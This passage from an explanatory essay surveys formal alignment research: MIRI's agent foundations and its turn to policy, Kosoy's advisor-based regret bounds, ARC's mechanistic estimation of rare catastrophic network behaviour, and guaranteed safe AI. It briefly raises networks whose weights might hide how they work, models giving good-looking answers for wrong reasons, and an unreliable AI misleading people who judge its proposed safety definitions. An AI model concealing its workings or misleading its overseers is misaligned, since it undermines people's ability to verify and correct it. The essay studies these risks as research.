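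That verdict did not cover agent foundations, which continued on a smaller scale. MIRI named infra-Bayesianism and Scott Garrabrant's theory of Cartesian frames as the two most interesting pieces of public work it had produced that year. Garrabrant's theory derives the boundary between agent and environment from how one chooses to divide up a situation, rather than assuming that the boundary is fixed.

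Support for agent foundations later weakened. In its January 2024 mission and strategy update, MIRI wrote that the field, including its own work, had made little progress relative to what was needed. It put policy and public communication ahead of research. MIRI's *April 2024 newsletter* (2024) said that the organisation had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and, by comparison, more hopeful about international agreements to stop frontier AI development. In June, MIRI (2024) announced that the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month to work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky had come to doubt that such work would yield significant results soon enough.

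In a footnote to the January update, however, a MIRI staff member argued that research was still the organisation's main advantage in the medium to long term and that experience in agent foundations could help with safety standards. A reader of the update estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, and thought this was too few to justify despair.

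MIRI's record is evidence that the mathematics cannot be done before general AI is built, at least in the time its leaders expected to have. It is weaker evidence that the mathematics is impossible, since only a small group worked on it for about a decade, and formalising probability took almost three centuries. MIRI's leaders still held that theory was necessary because people should not build what they do not understand, but they began asking governments to stop the development of general AI.

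### An agent that asks for help

In 2018 Vanessa Kosoy set out her learning-theoretic agenda, which continues the search for formal guarantees. She treats alignment as a problem of learning what a user wants, and aims to prove regret bounds for agents that do this. Infra-Bayesianism is part of the agenda.

One of its early results concerns traps, such as the hallway where opening one door locks the other for good. In 2019 Kosoy proved a regret bound for agents that can hand some decisions to an advisor. The bound assumes that the advisor avoids traps and has at least a small chance of taking the best action. In the hallway, an agent could let the advisor open a door and carry on from there. The agent learns when to ask by comparing its remaining hypotheses, and over a long life it needs the advisor for only a small share of its decisions.

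The proof covers only finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses. It also requires an advisor who can recognise the traps, which a person may be unable to do when supervising a system whose actions they do not understand. Still, it replaces an impossible demand, that the agent avoid every trap without evidence, with a condition that people can examine. In Kosoy's later proposals, an agent finds its user among the computations in the world and infers the user's goals. These proposals depend on infra-Bayesian physicalism and are much further from use.

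### Estimates that compete with sampling

Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of reflective oracles, founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for a different kind of guarantee. ARC wants to use a network's weights to estimate how often the network would do something catastrophic, even if it never does so in tests. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), progress sped up once the group adopted the more specific goal of predicting a network's outputs better than random sampling does.

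ARC calls its estimates mechanistic. It makes them without assuming that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. A researcher at ARC illustrates this by estimating an average score for the numbers up to $2^{30}$, where a number scores 1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose that 60 of 100 randomly chosen numbers score 1 and 40 score −1. Sampling gives an estimate of 20/100, or 0.2. Mechanistic estimation starts from the presumption that the scores balance out and are unrelated to one another. The 100 known scores add up to 20 and the rest are presumed to add up to 0, so the estimate is $20/2^{30}$, or about 0.00000002. The true average is very close to zero, so the mechanistic estimate is far more accurate here.

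If the presumption were wrong, the mechanistic estimate could be very inaccurate. ARC hopes that any such failure has a reason, which someone could give to the estimator as "advice". ARC's *AlgZoo* states the resulting conjecture, called the matching sampling principle. Under this principle, given suitable advice, some mechanistic procedure has a mean squared error at least as low as that of random sampling, for any computing budget.

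*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at ARC, proves a result of this kind for networks with random weights. The task is to find a network's average output when its inputs are independent and normally distributed. For a single unit, calculus gives the exact answer. If the unit's input has mean 0 and variance 1, and the unit replaces negative values with zero, its average output is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.399. An average of 100 random samples would typically be off by about 0.06.

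In a wide network, each later unit adds up many weakly related signals, so its input is still nearly normal. Instead of running inputs through the network, the algorithm tracks the average signal in each unit and how the signals vary together, layer by layer. For more accuracy, it also tracks higher cumulants, which are zero for a normal distribution and so measure how far the signals depart from one.

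For a network of width $n$ with a fixed number of layers, sampling needs a time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ to bring the typical error down to $\varepsilon$. Wu and colleagues proved that their best method needs at most about

$$\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2},$$

provided $\varepsilon$ is no larger than about $1/n$. Apart from constants, it is therefore $n$ times as fast. The proof applies to units that compute polynomials, though the researchers expect it to extend further. In experiments with the more usual units that cut off negative values, networks with four hidden layers and a width of 256 gave the method an advantage over budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases it matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

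The results for rare events matter more for safety. A million samples will most likely miss an event with a probability of one in 100 million. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the new method sometimes estimated probabilities this small to within 30%, using a similar amount of arithmetic. The researchers also used its estimates to train a small network, but this worked no better than ordinary training. In practice, the method often takes longer than sampling because nobody has adapted it to the hardware.

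All of this depends on the weights being random. Training creates structure in the weights, so particular departures from the normal distribution can become important, and the algorithm has no way to identify which ones to track. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extends the approach to logical formulae and other mathematical problems, but these are also random. *AlgZoo* presents trained models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that nobody has yet fully explained.

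Studying a finished network could also fail in the worst case, because its weights might hide how it works. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. ARC therefore plans to follow training and record structure as it forms. The researcher at ARC admits that the group does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into advice, and has no clear definition of "mechanistic".

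ARC's approach avoids one weakness of MIRI's because its researchers can check each estimate against a measured answer and quickly find out when an idea is wrong. So far, their estimates have passed this test only for untrained networks.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed a framework called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts: a mathematical model of the world the AI will affect, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces either a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in that model or a bound on the probability that it fails to. The AI can be a neural network that nobody understands. The framework formalises the task and its surroundings, so it does not need a theory of intelligence.

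In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of small experimental networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. One was that if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn. Each network had 300 units that could be on or off, which allows $2^{300}$ combinations, but the verifier could exclude most of them without checking them one by one. The networks had only five inputs, such as distance and speed, and the properties were easy to write down. Language models have vastly more units, and a requirement such as "do not help anyone cause serious harm" is much harder to express mathematically.

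A proof also applies only to the model of the world it uses. Suppose a verifier proves that a system fails at most once in a million uses if the model is right. If there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important, and the system would then fail once in a thousand uses, the overall failure rate is at most about 11 in a million, and 10 of those 11 failures come from the possible omission. Guaranteed safe AI is therefore most promising for limited jobs in well-understood surroundings, such as controlling a power grid. To build a general assistant this way, designers would have to formalise much of human life.

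### Whether AI will supply the theory

If people are too slow to work out the mathematics, AI systems might do it. They already do much of the work of formalising proofs, but for the Lean library of learning theory, people planned the proofs and Claude Code wrote out the steps. To supply the missing theory, AI systems would also have to plan the proofs and find results that nobody has proved.

Soares anticipated this proposal in a footnote to his MIRI essay. He expected people to hand many technical problems to machines, but thought it hard to trust an unreliable reasoner to design reliable reasoning. Formal proofs weaken his objection, because people can check a proof without trusting its author. If an AI proved Kosoy's regret bound for a much larger class of environments, or extended ARC's estimator to another kind of network, the AI's honesty would not matter.

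But Lean would also accept a correct proof that an agent satisfies a useless definition of safety. Some of the missing theory is not yet precise enough for a prover to work on. For instance, ARC hopes to detect when a model produces a good-looking answer for the wrong reasons, but the researcher at ARC writes that nobody has turned this hope into a well-defined conjecture. AI systems may also help propose definitions, but people will have to judge these by argument and example, as they judged Turing's, and an unreliable AI system could mislead them as they do so.
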